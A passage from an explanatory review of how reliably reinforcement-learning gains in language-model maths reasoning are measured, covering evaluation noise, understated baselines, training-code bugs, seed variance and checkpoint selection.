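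Data noise is the explanation. Because std(d) reflects how unevenly the improvement is spread over the questions, the test assesses whether the lead would probably persist on another 30 problems of the same kind. If success probabilities have the correlation of 0.9 assumed in the earlier AIME example, the standard error from data noise is about 3.0 points. The total standard error is then 3.8 points, and t is only 1.6. STILL-3 is probably better than its starting model on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, but the result is too weak to show that it is better at competition problems in general.

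A gain is less likely to pass the test when it is concentrated in a few questions. Suppose a model improves by 70 points on each of five questions and does not change on the other 25. Its average rises by 11.7 points, the same as Open Reasoner Zero's gain on AIME 2024, but t is 2.41, just below the threshold. Differences in concentration also explain why FastCuRL's 7.6-point lead passed while the 10.3-point lead of another model, DisCO, did not.

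Multiple comparisons weaken STILL-3's case further. Twelve models in the results were trained from the same small distilled model, and among twelve leads one or two will look impressive by luck. If the models were equally good, sampling noise alone would produce a lead of at least 2.6 standard errors with a probability of about 0.005. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this by twelve, which gives about 0.06.

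The same reasoning counts against the conclusion that reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing from this starting point. Twelve models on six benchmarks make 72 tests, and at the 1% level fewer than one should pass by chance. Nineteen passed, across six of the models. The tests are not independent, since the models share a starting model, but that is far too many to attribute to luck. Nemotron-RR, a model from Nvidia's long-running ProRL training recipe, passed all six and reached 48.3% on AIME 2024. Of the six models that passed none, two were the L1 models, which were trained to give shorter answers, so a higher score was not the main aim of their training.

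### How supervised fine-tuning compared

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate written solutions. For the models here, a larger reasoning model usually wrote these solutions. Hochlehnert and colleagues found supervised fine-tuning more reliable than reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 12.3% on AIME 2024 and 7.3% on AIME 2025. Of the models fine-tuned from it, OpenThinker3 scored 66.7% and 57.0%, and OpenR1 scored 48.3% and 35.5%. None of the models the team tested that used reinforcement learning directly on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model came close to these scores.

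These results compare different starting points as well as different methods. A model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions gains some of that model's ability, whereas reinforcement learning uses only the model's own attempts. The DeepSeek-R1 distillations had already been trained by imitation before anyone applied reinforcement learning to them. For such models, the advantage of supervised fine-tuning is less clear. Light-R1 applied more supervised fine-tuning to the 7-billion-parameter distillation and gained 0.7 points on AIME 2024, while Skywork-OR1 applied reinforcement learning to the same model and gained 8.4, with a further significant gain of 10.7 on AIME 2025.

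The evidence is also mixed at 32 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning raised Light-R1's larger version from 67.0% to 76.7% on AIME 2024. DAPO used reinforcement learning to raise an ordinary Qwen2.5 model from 8.0% to 43.0% on AIME 2024 and from 2.3% to 32.3% on AIME 2025. INTELLECT-2, which added reinforcement learning to the already strong QwQ-32B, showed no gain.

### Later re-evaluations

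In October 2026, Yang re-tested 20 models against the reasoning models they had started from, with eight answers per problem. The tests included 300 physics problems, MATH-500 and 276 recent contest problems, some of which were newer than every model in the study. Physics makes up at most about 1% of the training data in most of these recipes, so the physics problems test whether a gain extends beyond mathematics.

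Yang separates the change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is the change from reaching an answer before the token limit more often. Reliability is the change from getting more of the finished answers right. Reach is the score the trained model earns on problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight finished attempts, minus the score the starting model earns on problems that the trained model failed in the same way. Suppose a model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 48%. If training raises the share of finished answers to 90% and leaves their accuracy at 80%, the score rises to 72%, and all 24 points come from finishing.

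At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in scores. A larger limit often gave the starting model the same benefit without training. On problems where trained models did better at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. A short limit can also put trained models at a disadvantage. Models trained to reason at greater length scored below their starting models on physics at 16,000 tokens, but not at the limit used in their training. Yang therefore recommends comparing models at or above that limit.

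Reliability still rose in all 16 recipes whose starting models had enough tokens to finish at least 93% of their physics answers, by 3.2 points on average. These recipes include STILL-3 but not Open-RS3, whose physics score changed by 0.3 points (95% interval −0.7 to 1.4). These results agree with the earlier finding for Open-RS3 and suggest that STILL-3's small lead was at least partly real. An improvement of about 3 points is too small to detect on 30 AIME questions, so a row without significant results in the 2025 table could still reflect a modest gain. Part of the measured rise may come from the form of the answers, because the automatic checker was strict. In a sample of 40 problems where a trained model did better, 12 of the differences were due to answer form or grading.

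Reach added at most 2.1 points on any problem set. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just five remained after further sampling and reading. Hochlehnert and colleagues had found a similar pattern using pass@k for k up to 128. DeepScaleR and FastCuRL beat their starting model on single attempts but generally scored slightly below it with many attempts. Both results suggest that the gains come mainly from greater consistency on problems the starting model could already solve.

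Another re-evaluation from October 2026, *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), tested the effect of the program that extracts the answer from a model's text. It scored the same stored outputs twice, once with extraction programs from public code and once with a program that accepts an answer either inside a formatted box or stated in the text. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, four models from the SimpleRL project showed an average gain of 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 points with the more tolerant one. The starting models had often given the right answer in a sentence, where the public programs did not look first. By this comparison, format accounted for 82% of the larger gain, and independent language-model readers put the share at 77%.

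This problem probably affects the MATH-500 results much less. On MATH-500 and a set of school-level word problems, Lyu found that 96 to 97% of the outputs with a readable answer contained a box, both before and after training. Lyu also found almost no gain from format on either set. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with another recipe also gained almost nothing from format, even on multiple-choice questions.

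### One released model per recipe

Each row in these re-evaluations covers one released model, so the comparisons don't measure variation between training seeds. A recipe would look better than it is if its team released the best of several runs, or worse if the team had only one run and it was unlucky. DeepScaleR's results are good evidence that the released model improved on its starting point, but weaker evidence that following the same recipe will produce an equally good model. Similarly, STILL-3's results cannot show that its recipe usually yields only a small gain.

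Released models also differ in training data, number of steps and algorithm, so a re-evaluation can't identify which of these made one better than another. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) addresses this by retraining models with the same GRPO recipe and changing only how training questions are selected or weighted. GRPO with uniformly drawn questions improved Qwen2.5-7B by 7.76 points overall and Llama-3.1-8B by 10.25. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average results of eight more elaborate methods were within 0.97 points of one another, and none was clearly better than uniform selection. The experiment could not rule out small differences, or larger ones after longer training.

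## Understated baselines and faulty comparison code

The gain from training is the trained model's score minus the baseline, which is the model's score before training. If the baseline is measured ten points too low and the trained model's score is correct, the reported gain is ten points too large. Running more seeds does not help, because the baseline is too low in every run. The same problem arises when a paper compares a new training method with an older one and a bug in the older method's code lowers its score.

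### Starting scores in seven papers

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in the online essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, checked the starting scores reported in seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, three papers that rewarded models for their own confidence, and one on training with a single problem. They compared these scores with Alibaba's official figures for its Qwen models or with the standardised scores of Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers the reported starting score was significantly lower, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the official or standardised figure for the untrained one.

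The essay compares published numbers and reports no new tests, so its explanations are inferences from the settings each paper described. The suspected causes are prompts that did not produce the expected answer format, programs that failed to find answers in the model's output, unsuitable sampling temperatures, low limits on answer length, and prompts without worked examples. A tester can correct all of these without training the model.

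The choice of answer extraction program can by itself create or erase a measured gain. Lyu compared extraction programs on the same answers to 500 multiple-choice science questions. The measured gain from training was 30.6 points with two of the programs and 1.0 with a third, while a fourth showed a loss of 1.8. Lyu recommends reporting how often the program finds any answer in the untrained model's output, which a researcher can measure before training starts.

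The table applies the baseline comparison to MATH-500 scores from two of the seven papers. In one, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on copies of a single algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. The standardised starting scores come from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

| Paper | Starting model and reward | Published start | Standardised start | After training | Published gain | Gain from standardised start |
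|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct answers | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, coin flips | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, any boxed answer | 49.4 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one problem | 51.0 | 64.3 | 79.2 | 28.2 | 14.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distillation (1.5B), one problem | 71.0 | 84.9 | 80.0 | 9.0 | −4.9 |

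In the last row, the trained model scored about five points below the standardised score of the model it started from. A likely cause is that Wang and colleagues cut off this model's answers at 8,192 tokens, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues found that reasoning models need at least 32,000. Some of the nine-point gain may therefore come from the model learning to finish within the limit.

Two other choices in the one-problem experiments favoured the trained models. Wang and colleagues tested the starting models in the BF16 number format but the trained ones in the more precise FP32. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 36.0% in BF16 and 39.6% in FP32, and the paper used the lower figure. Wang and colleagues also saved a copy of the model every 20 steps, for up to 2,000 steps, and by default reported the scores of the copy with the best average on the test benchmarks. The reported result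 could therefore be the best of about a hundred, while the baseline came from a single test.

### Measuring the random-reward gain from a higher start

The coin-flip experiment, which used random rewards, attracted the most attention of the results in the table. Adding its 21.4-point gain to the published starting score of 49.4% gives a final score of 70.8%, only 6.5 points above the standardised starting score of 64.3%. By the same calculation, the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 to 14.2 points. Random rewards then achieve less than half of the gain from correct ones, compared with almost three quarters in the published figures. The smaller gain is also harder to distinguish from chance. If the two scores came from independent single tests, 6.5 points would be about 2.2 standard errors.

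This calculation is only a rough indication, because the starting and final scores come from different test procedures. If the standardised procedure also raised the trained models' scores by 15 points, the published gains would be correct. Settling this requires testing both models the same way, and Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release their trained models and the models' individual answers.

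It is also unclear which starting score is right. The SimpleRL-Zoo and Absolute Zero projects reported 63.6% and 64.8% for the same untrained model, in line with the standardised figure. Alibaba reported 55.4%, between the two disputed figures, on the full MATH test set with four worked examples in the prompt. MATH-500 is a random sample from that set, so the choice of problems should change the score by only about 2 points. The differences therefore come mainly from how people ran the test.

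Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 12 to 15 points for three other recipes with the same starting model, which supports the adjusted figure of 14.2 for correct rewards. Those recipes used informative rewards, so they can't be used to check the 6.5 points for random rewards.

### A prompt of placeholder text

Shao and colleagues themselves provided better evidence on this question by testing the untrained model with five prompts while keeping the rest of the procedure the same. The model scored 49.4% with Alibaba's default prompt, which puts the instruction to reason step by step and box the final answer in the system message, before the user's text. It scored 63.2% with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt, which puts the same instruction after the question. It scored 61.6% with the prompt used by Hochlehnert and colleagues, so the difference between that prompt and Alibaba's accounts for about 12 of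 the 15 points between the two disputed baselines.

Shao and colleagues got the highest score, 68.8%, by placing a paragraph of "lorem ipsum" before each question. This raised the score by 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as 300 steps of training on coin-flip rewards. Other irrelevant prompts did not always help, so this is not a general method, but it shows how sensitive the model is to its prompt.

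Better formatting explains little of the increase. The checker could read a final answer in 78.9% of responses with the default prompt and 84.1% with the placeholder text. Assuming it marked all unreadable responses wrong, the model was right in 62.6% of the readable responses with the default prompt and 81.8% with the placeholder text. At the original accuracy, the extra readable answers contribute only about 3 of the 19.4 points. The other 16 come from higher accuracy among the readable responses.

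Shao and colleagues then trained the model separately with each prompt. It started at 49.4% with Alibaba's default prompt, 63.2% with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt and 55.8% with a short prompt that labels the question "Math Problem", but reached similar final scores with all three. Higher starting scores meant smaller gains, as assumed in the adjusted figures. Shao and colleagues suggest that prompting brings out some of the behaviours that training easily elicits, and that training can add others.

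### The replies, and whether learning a format counts

In a follow-up post, the Spurious Rewards team acknowledged that prompt sensitivity makes baselines in different papers hard to compare, but maintained that their findings held across several prompts. The February 2026 revision of their paper keeps the gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points. Its abstract now adds that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Chandak and colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

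In an appendix, Wang and colleagues address the objection that training on one problem only corrects the model's format. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a reward for any answer the checker could read, right or wrong. This raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when the reward required a correct answer. The format reward therefore produced 80% of the gain seen with the correct-answer reward. But Qwen2.5-Math models also improve with coin-flip rewards, which carry no information about format, so this result doesn't show that formatting accounts for 80% of the gain.

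Another test put the wind-pressure problem and a solution written by the model itself into the prompt, with no training. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, close to the 79.2% it reached through training, and it did slightly better than the trained model on three of the other five benchmarks. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 59.0% with the example and 72.8% with training. The worked example therefore gave the larger model most of the benefit of training but left the smaller one well below its trained score.

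Poor extraction does not explain the low scores in this case. Wang and colleagues had another language model judge whether each response contained the correct answer, boxed or not. Under this method, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 35.8%, almost the same as the 36.0% from the checker, so the checker had missed few correct answers. Repetition is a more likely cause. About 40% of this model's MATH-500 responses, and about 20% of the larger model's, became repetitive towards the end, which can prevent the model from reaching a final answer.

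Training a model to stop repeating itself and state its answer clearly makes it more useful, but this is different from teaching it to solve harder problems, and usually easier. Chandak and colleagues argue that a paper claiming better reasoning should at least show a larger gain than good prompting achieves without further training. They concede that comparing a trained model without worked examples to an untrained one with them is not entirely fair. But if a prompt closes most of the gap, the gap is weak evidence of new reasoning ability.

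### Two bugs that weakened supervised fine-tuning

Baselines can also be too low because of errors in training code. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) identifies two such errors behind a series of apparent advances. The standard recipe trains a model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on written solutions and then by reinforcement learning. Newer "mixed-policy" methods, such as LUFFY and ReLIFT, combine the written solutions with the model's own attempts during reinforcement learning, and their papers reported better results than the standard recipe.

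The larger error was in DeepSpeed, a widely used library for training on many processors. A batch of examples is often too large for a graphics processor's memory, so the program divides it into micro-batches. It calculates a gradient (the direction in which to change the parameters) for each micro-batch, then adds the gradients together to make one update. To save more memory, researchers can run the optimizer, which makes the update, on the computer's main processor. When they did this, DeepSpeed copied only the first micro-batch's gradient to the main processor. If a batch had eight equal micro-batches, seven eighths of the examples had no effect on the update.

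The bug did not stop training or produce an error message, and the model still improved, but less than it should have. It entered DeepSpeed in September 2024 and affected several programs built on it, including OpenRLHF, which LUFFY's developers used for their SFT baseline. They trained LUFFY itself with verl, a framework that does not use DeepSpeed, so the bug weakened only the baseline. DeepSpeed's maintainers have since accepted a fix from Limozin and colleagues.

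The second error was in how OpenRLHF averaged the loss, which measures how improbable the model finds each token of a written solution. Training should minimise the average over all tokens, but OpenRLHF averaged within each mini-batch and then averaged those results. Suppose one mini-batch has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.4 and another has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The correct average is 500/1,100, or about 0.45, but the average of the two averages is 0.7, because each token in the shorter mini-batch counts ten times as much as one in the longer. Averaging by mini-batch works in the initial training of language models, where programs pack text into blocks of equal length, but written solutions vary in length.

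Limozin and colleagues repeated the SFT of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each error corrected separately, using three training runs per version. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks and one general-knowledge test was 48.3% with both errors present. It rose to 49.1% with only the loss corrected, 53.4% with only the optimizer corrected, and 54.0% with both corrected. An independent implementation in verl reached 53.8%, which is good evidence that the corrected code works as intended.

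A third SFT baseline, used for comparison with another mixed-policy method called SRFT, was weak because its learning rate was ten times lower than in the other papers. The SRFT paper reported 49.7% for SFT and 55.9% for SRFT on the same six tests, a lead of 6.2 points. Limozin and colleagues obtained 53.8% for SFT with the usual settings, which reduces the lead to 2.1 points.

The next table compares the corrected recipe with the mixed-policy methods. Scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks for the Qwen model and five for Llama. An asterisk marks a score from Limozin and colleagues' own single run of the method.

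| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| Corrected SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 17.0 |
| LUFFY | 46.3* | 14.4* |
| ReLIFT | 48.8* | 15.6* |

On Qwen, the corrected recipe scores 3.8 points higher than SRFT, the best mixed-policy method. However, SRFT's score is a published figure that another group measured, and results can differ between groups by as much as this lead. When Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY, it scored 46.3%, which is 3.8 points below its published 50.1%. Outside mathematics, SRFT's published average was higher than the corrected recipe's, at 62.5% against 59.9%.

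The 22.2-point lead on Llama is much too large for that explanation, although the three published scores in that column come from tests with a simpler prompt. Llama's original training included less mathematics, and the mixed-policy methods gave it few correct attempts to learn from. After SFT, about 60% of its attempts earned a reward at the start of reinforcement learning.

These results overturn the published comparisons, but they do not show that mixed-policy training is useless, because nobody has tested it on a model that has first had correct SFT. Limozin and colleagues also could not confirm the exact SFT settings behind the ReLIFT and HPT papers, and assumed that the same errors affected both. Reinforcement learning still added 4.8 points to the stronger, corrected SFT baseline on Qwen and 9.8 on Llama, far more than the variation between the three training runs.

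## What repeated training runs show

Limozin and colleagues trained each version three times, so they could compare their gains with the variation between runs. Researchers can't make this comparison from a single run, a problem they encountered in other uses of reinforcement learning years before RLVR existed.

### Earlier evidence from simulated robots and games

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed. They divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages differed significantly on a standard test, even though both groups used the same algorithm.

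Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, far more often than earlier papers had. Conclusions based on the average of a few runs often did not hold up under a fuller statistical analysis. Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting intervals instead of single numbers, and warned that some papers inflated their results by using the highest score reached during training. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, still lists sensitivity to initialisation as a weakness of these methods, and adds that they can settle on a poor solution with no diagnostic sign that this has happened.

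Most of those agents began as randomly initialised networks and learned everything from rewards. A language model begins RLVR with abilities from its earlier training, so repeated runs should end with more similar results. Results from several 2026 papers can be used to check this.

### A lead that disappeared in two more runs

GRPO gives every correct rollout in a group the same advantage, so a common way of solving a problem receives more total reinforcement than a rare one. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, changed this with Cue-GRPO, which sorts the correct rollouts by the mathematical operations they use and gives more weight to the less common kinds. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 problems with GRPO and Cue-GRPO, using three training seeds, then sampled 256 answers to each of 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. The paper's main results come from one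 of these seeds, seed 42.

| Training seed | GRPO pass@1 | Cue-GRPO pass@1 | GRPO pass@256 | Cue-GRPO pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| 7 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| 123 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 44.4 | 46.7 |

With seed 42, Cue-GRPO leads by one point at pass@1. The model gave 2.52 more correct answers per problem out of 256, and resampling the problems gives a 95% interval of 1.14 to 4.09, which excludes zero. That interval applies only to the two models trained with seed 42. The lead is absent with the other two seeds, and the average over all three is only 0.1 points.

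These pass@1 scores also measure training-seed variance with unusually little sampling noise. Each score is based on 23,040 answers, so its sampling error is at most 0.2 points. The standard deviation across the three GRPO runs is 0.6 points, about three times as large. The starting model scored 6.3%, so GRPO raised the score by 1.3 to 2.4 points, depending on the seed.

Cue-GRPO leads GRPO at pass@256 with all three seeds, but by only four, three and two problems. With seed 42, Cue-GRPO solved eight problems that GRPO missed, and GRPO solved four that Cue-GRPO missed. Cue-GRPO produced only 12 correct answers across those eight problems. A problem that a model solves an average of 1.5 times in 256 attempts would go unsolved in about 22% of repeated tests, so some of these wins could change if the same models were tested again. A single pair of runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds some support,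 with a lead of 3.4 points at pass@256 and no lead at pass@1.

### The size of the spread in other papers

Three other studies repeated RLVR training on mathematics. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) changed the critic, the second network in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which estimates the expected reward. In their method, GenAC, the critic generates written reasoning before it gives its estimate. They ran GRPO and VC-PPO, a version of PPO with a conventional pretrained critic, three times each, but GenAC only once.

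Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, added a bonus to GRPO for correct answers to which the model currently assigns a low probability. They trained models of two sizes with this method, called VEPO, and with plain GRPO, using the same three seeds. VEPO beat GRPO on a six-benchmark average by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points with 1.5 billion parameters, and by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points with 7 billion.

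In *Let Credit Follow Computation*, Shi, Kang and Zhu (2026) compared GRPO with CompPO, a PPO variant that uses the model's attention pattern to set how much credit for the outcome passes back to earlier tokens. They trained Qwen3-4B with five seeds per method and tested it on 500 held-out problems. At the end of training, GRPO scored between 52.9% and 54.7%, and CompPO between 60.8% and 62.0%.

A fourth study used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek and spent weeks building new training sets to improve its accuracy. They then trained one configuration with three different seeds, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been trying to interpret.

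The table gives the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe.

| Study | Method | Runs | Score | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | GRPO | 3 | AIME 2024, 16 answers per question | 1.2 |
| Shan and colleagues | GRPO | 3 | Average of six benchmarks | 0.4 |
| Fu and colleagues | GRPO, 1.5B model | 3 | Average of six benchmarks | 0.5 |
| Fu and colleagues | VEPO, 1.5B model | 3 | Average of six benchmarks | 0.6 |
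| Shi and colleagues | GRPO | 5 | 500 held-out problems | 0.7 |
| Shi and colleagues | CompPO | 5 | 500 held-out problems | 0.4 |
| Cao and colleagues | GRPO | 3 | 90 AIME problems, pass@1 | 0.6 |
| Cao and colleagues | GRPO | 3 | 90 AIME problems, pass@256 | 2.3 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Supervised fine-tuning | 3 | 1,000 Greek questions | 4.4 |

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) reported a margin of error of a similar order of magnitude in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They fitted an S-shaped curve to a model's pass rate during training and used it to estimate the ceiling that the recipe would approach. Based on three independent runs of one recipe, they set the margin of error on that ceiling at ±2 percentage points. This margin is not directly comparable with the table because the ceiling is extrapolated, which adds error from fitting the curve.

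### Why the spreads differ

Much of the difference between repeated training runs comes from evaluation noise. The three GRPO runs by Shan and colleagues scored 26.5%, 24.2% and 24.6% on AIME 2024, a range of 2.3 points, but their six-benchmark averages lie within 0.7 points of one another. Single AIME evaluations of one model have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so an average of 16 evaluations should have one of about 1.2 points without any retraining, which matches the standard deviation of the three runs' scores. Applying the same calculation to the three small tests among the six benchmarks gives a sampling error of almost 0.4 points for the overall average, again similar to the spread between runs. These results therefore set a rough upper limit on training-seed variance in that experiment but don't show that there was any.

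Averaging over benchmarks can also hide differences between runs, because a gain on one test can offset a loss on another. Scores on individual benchmarks can therefore vary more across runs than the average does.

The large spread in the Greek experiment has a different origin. In the low-scoring run, 41% of answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. Its accuracy on logic questions was 35.6%, compared with 56.2% and 54.0%. A change in one behavior, such as how the model ends its answers, can lower scores across a whole test. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that the spread looks more like an occasional failure than symmetric variation around a mean.

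Reinforcement learning can fail in the same way with aggressive settings. Shi and colleagues also ran ordinary PPO with six combinations of learning rate and drift penalty, using two seeds for each. They called a run stable if it ended no worse than the starting model, lost less than 15 points from its peak, and did not stay below the starting score for five checkpoints in a row. In three of the six combinations, one seed gave a stable run and the other did not. A standard deviation describes such results poorly because the outcomes are closer to binary than to normally distributed.

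The starting model and the length of training probably matter too, though none of these papers varies either one alone. Cao and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters at a low learning rate, which limits how far two runs can diverge. Longer training gives early differences more time to grow, but it can also shrink them if the runs approach the same maximum score. In the GRPO runs by Shi and colleagues, the standard deviation was 0.5 points at each run's best checkpoint and 0.7 at the end of training.

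### Best and final checkpoints

A paper can report the score of a run's last checkpoint or, as in the one-problem experiments, its highest-scoring checkpoint. Shi and colleagues report both scores, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 56.2% | 53.8% | 2.4 |
| CompPO | 61.7% | 61.4% | 0.3 |

GRPO's best checkpoint scores 2.4 points higher than its final one, which is more than three times the standard deviation between runs. A paper that compared the two could report this gap as an improvement even though the method is the same. The choice of checkpoint also changes CompPO's lead over GRPO, which is 5.5 points when both methods use their best checkpoint, 7.6 when both use their final one, and 7.9 when CompPO's best is compared with GRPO's final.

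Part of this inflation is luck. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent error of one point, the highest score will be 1.5 points too high on average. The rest is real deterioration, since a model can improve and then get worse as training continues. The two published figures aren't enough to separate these causes, but the score dropped by 2.1 to 2.7 points in every GRPO run, and that consistency suggests that deterioration played a large part.

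Choosing the best checkpoint is legitimate if it is chosen on one set of problems and scored on another. Shi and colleagues treat the final checkpoint as their primary result and tested it on seven other benchmarks, where GRPO averaged 57.5%, slightly below the untrained model's 58.2%, and CompPO averaged 61.7%. These scores come from one checkpoint per method, so the five seeds can't be used to judge how stable they are. CompPO led GRPO by five questions on AIME 2024 and trailed it by two on AIME 2025.

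### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two methods each have a standard deviation of σ between runs, and a researcher trains each method n times. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is σ√(2/n). The difference counts as significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a real gain Δ to pass this threshold in 80% of experiments, it must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting Δ = 2.80 σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

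n = 2 (2.80 σ / Δ)² ≈ 15.7 (σ / Δ)²

Detecting a gain half as large therefore takes four times as many runs. The table applies the formula to several of the spreads above, rounding up the number of runs.

| Standard deviation between runs | 5-point gain | 2-point gain | 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 runs per method | 99 | 393 |
| 4.4 points (Greek fine-tuning) | 13 | 76 | 304 |
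| 1.2 points (GRPO on AIME 2024) | 1 | 6 | 23 |
| 0.5 points (six-benchmark average) | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos use the same formula but require a higher power, 90%, which changes the 0.84 to 1.28. They would have needed about 11 runs per method to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points. They could not do that many runs in either case.

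The small entries in the table are too low because the formula assumes that σ is known. A researcher has to estimate σ from the same few runs, and a single run gives no estimate. Using a t-test to account for this raises the requirement for a one-point gain with σ at 0.5 from 4 runs to about 6. The large entries change little.

The standard deviation in the formula includes evaluation noise, which takes much less compute to reduce than variation from training. Suppose a single AIME evaluation has a sampling error of 5 points and training adds a standard deviation of 1 point. The combined spread is 5.1 points, and detecting a two-point gain takes 103 runs per method. With 16 answers per question, the spread falls to 1.6 points and 11 runs per method are enough. A researcher who sees a large spread between runs should therefore first sample more answers from the models already trained.

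### What three runs can establish

Three runs can show that a result depends on one lucky seed, as they did for Cue-GRPO at pass@1, but they are less useful for confirming a result. If two methods are equally good, one will still lead in all three paired runs a quarter of the time. For a paired t-test on three pairs to reach the 5% level, the average lead must be at least about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the three leads.

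VEPO passes this test easily. Its average lead is 2.2 points at both model sizes, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3 points. Cue-GRPO's pass@256 lead passes more narrowly, with a p-value of about 0.035. Both calculations assume that the leads are normally distributed, and three values are too few to check that. Fu and colleagues say that their seeds support repeatability but not strong claims of significance.

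Three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to more than six times that value. An observed standard deviation of 0.4 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.2 to 2.5. Occasional failures are also easy to miss. If a recipe fails in one run out of five, all three runs will succeed about half the time.

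GenAC reports repeated runs only for its baselines. The single GenAC run averaged 51.9% on the six benchmarks, compared with means of 50.0% for GRPO and 50.9% for VC-PPO. Shan and colleagues describe GenAC as clearly distinguished from both. If it varies between runs as much as the baselines do, it leads GRPO by about 4.1 standard errors and VC-PPO by about 2.2. With so few runs, the threshold for significance is 2.8 standard errors, so only the lead over GRPO is significant. The additional seeds also raised VC-PPO's lead over GRPO from 0.2 points in the first pair of runs to 0.9 on average.

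CompPO has the strongest statistical case. All five of its runs scored higher than all five GRPO runs, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the methods were equal. But repeated runs can only show that CompPO beats this version of GRPO on these 500 problems. When Shi and colleagues gave GRPO 64 rollouts per update instead of 16, a single run finished at 56.2%, which cut CompPO's lead from 7.6 to 5.2 points.

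Selective publication also makes results harder for readers to judge. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes the published record as "the small fraction of runs that worked". If Cao and colleagues had published only seed 42, readers would not have known that it gave Cue-GRPO its largest lead on both measures in the table.

### Shared seeds and the cost of repetition

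Using the same seeds for both methods costs nothing extra and can reduce the number of runs. If the scores of paired runs have a correlation of r, the required number becomes

n ≈ 15.7 (1 − r) (σ / Δ)²

If two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.9 across seeds, pairing their runs by seed would cut the variance of the difference by a factor of ten. Some published results suggest a benefit on that scale. At pass@256, the standard error of Cue-GRPO's average lead over GRPO is 2.3 points without pairing and 0.6 points with it. An unpaired comparison could also mislead about which method is better, because GRPO's run with seed 42 scores higher than either Cue-GRPO run with a different seed.

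However, pairing runs by seed does not reliably reduce the standard error. At pass@1, GRPO did worst with the seed that was best for Cue-GRPO, so pairing increased the standard error from 0.35 to 0.45 points. A shared seed can give both methods the same questions in the same order and the same initial values for any new parameters, but the two runs have much less in common after the first update.

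Even with the same method and seed, a second training run may not reproduce the first. Cao and colleagues trained GRPO again with seed 42 and the same settings for a separate set of tests. The new run's pass@128 score was 37.8%, compared with 41.7% for the original, although some of the difference may be evaluation noise.

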